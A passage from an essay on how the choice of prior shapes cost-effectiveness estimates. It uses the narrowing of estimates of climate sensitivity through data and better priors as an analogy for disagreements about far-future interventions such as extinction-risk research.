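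In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because predicting a break with the past takes more explanation than predicting continuity. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if a long argument fails to persuade people chosen for their good track records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual presumption against long arguments about the future. That reply is weaker now, because the institute has scored some of the tournament's questions and found the superforecasters no more accurate than the experts overall and less accurate about AI.

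These gaps are also small compared with the effect of changing the prior: the two groups' final medians differ by a factor of about 170, while widening the prior in the earlier example changed the answer by a factor of almost 50,000. Even if everyone agreed on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, they could still disagree about how much a donation reduces that chance and how long a future the donation would protect.

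### Climate sensitivity

Evidence has narrowed at least one serious dispute over a wide prior. The dispute was about climate sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. A 1979 report for the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In the 2000s, many researchers tried to replace such judgements with formal probabilities. To avoid assuming anything, they often started from a uniform prior, such as one that treated every value from 0 to 20°C as equally likely.

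The results had long upper tails, which mattered a great deal for policy because, in Weitzman's theorem, the most extreme warming can dominate the calculation. In one case, it is easy to check how much of the tail came from the data. In 2006, Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory used satellite measurements to estimate how much more heat the Earth sends into space for each degree of warming. They got 2.3 watts per square metre, with a 95% range of 1.4 either way. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, and dividing that by 2.3 gives a sensitivity (the warming caused by a doubling) of about 1.6°C.

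This measurement leaves less than a 1% chance that sensitivity is above 6°C if the prior is uniform over the feedback, but about a 14% chance if the prior is uniform over sensitivity from 0 to 20°C. When the feedback is close to zero, a small change in it causes a large change in the warming, so the second prior puts most of its weight on a narrow band of feedbacks that the measurement can't quite exclude.

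James Annan and Julia Hargreaves criticized the use of uniform priors for climate sensitivity in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011). A uniform prior from 0 to 20°C gives a 70% chance that sensitivity is above 6°C before anyone looks at data. No climate scientist believed that, so the prior didn't represent ignorance or anyone's opinion. With priors they considered reasonable, the upper 95% limit on sensitivity fell to about 4°C, and was in any case well below 6°C.

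This removed a bad argument for a heavy tail, but a sceptic could still say that it had replaced one assumption with another. The rest of the case against the heavy tail came from data. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues published *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, which combined evidence from the warming since the 19th century, from climates of the distant past, including the last ice age, and from studies of individual processes such as cloud behaviour. Its 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and its 90% range was 2.3 to 4.7°C.

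Several weak lines of evidence can together make extreme values very unlikely. If each of three independent lines favors a climate sensitivity of 3°C over one of 6°C by five to one, together they favor it by 125 to one. The choice of prior then matters much less. When Sherwood and colleagues switched from a prior uniform over the feedback to one uniform over sensitivity, the top of their 90% range rose from 4.7 to 5.7°C. With the satellite data alone, the same kind of switch raised the upper limit by roughly ten degrees.

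In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the same range as in a 1979 estimate. In 2021, it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C.

### How far the comparison goes

Climate scientists had advantages that people arguing about the far future mostly lack. Climate sensitivity is a single quantity, and physics connects it to many things people can measure now. The Earth has also warmed and cooled many times. The lines of evidence are close to independent, because a mistake about the temperature of the ice age has little to do with a mistake in a satellite reading. By contrast, ten arguments for the enormous value of preventing extinction may all assume that the risk will fall and stay low, in which case they are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

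Still, the first half of the climate dispute needed no new data. Annan and Hargreaves worked out what a supposedly neutral prior implied and showed that nobody believed it. People who disagree about charities can do the same. A donor whose log-normal prior has a standard deviation of two powers of ten should accept that the average charity is 40,000 times as good as the median one. If the donor chooses half a power of ten instead, they should accept that only one charity in 30,000 is at least 100 times as good as the median. Both claims are about charities that exist today, so people can argue about them using data on health programmes.

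Some parts of the far-future question also resemble climate sensitivity. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters, the surface of the Moon and telescope counts of asteroids. These methods have different weaknesses, and people who start with different priors about asteroids should end up close together. The same goes for how long the Earth will stay habitable.

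Researchers could test part of the estimate of the research group's influence within a few years. Suppose the group's calculation assumes that governments adopt one proposal in ten, and a study of several thousand similar groups finds that the real figure is one in 1,000. The group's estimate would then be 100 times too high. With 10^16 lives at stake and the ripple effects assumed earlier, the group's advantage over the nets would fall from a factor of 909 to about nine. The calculation also depends on whether an adopted policy would go on protecting people for a million years, and the study would provide almost no evidence about that.
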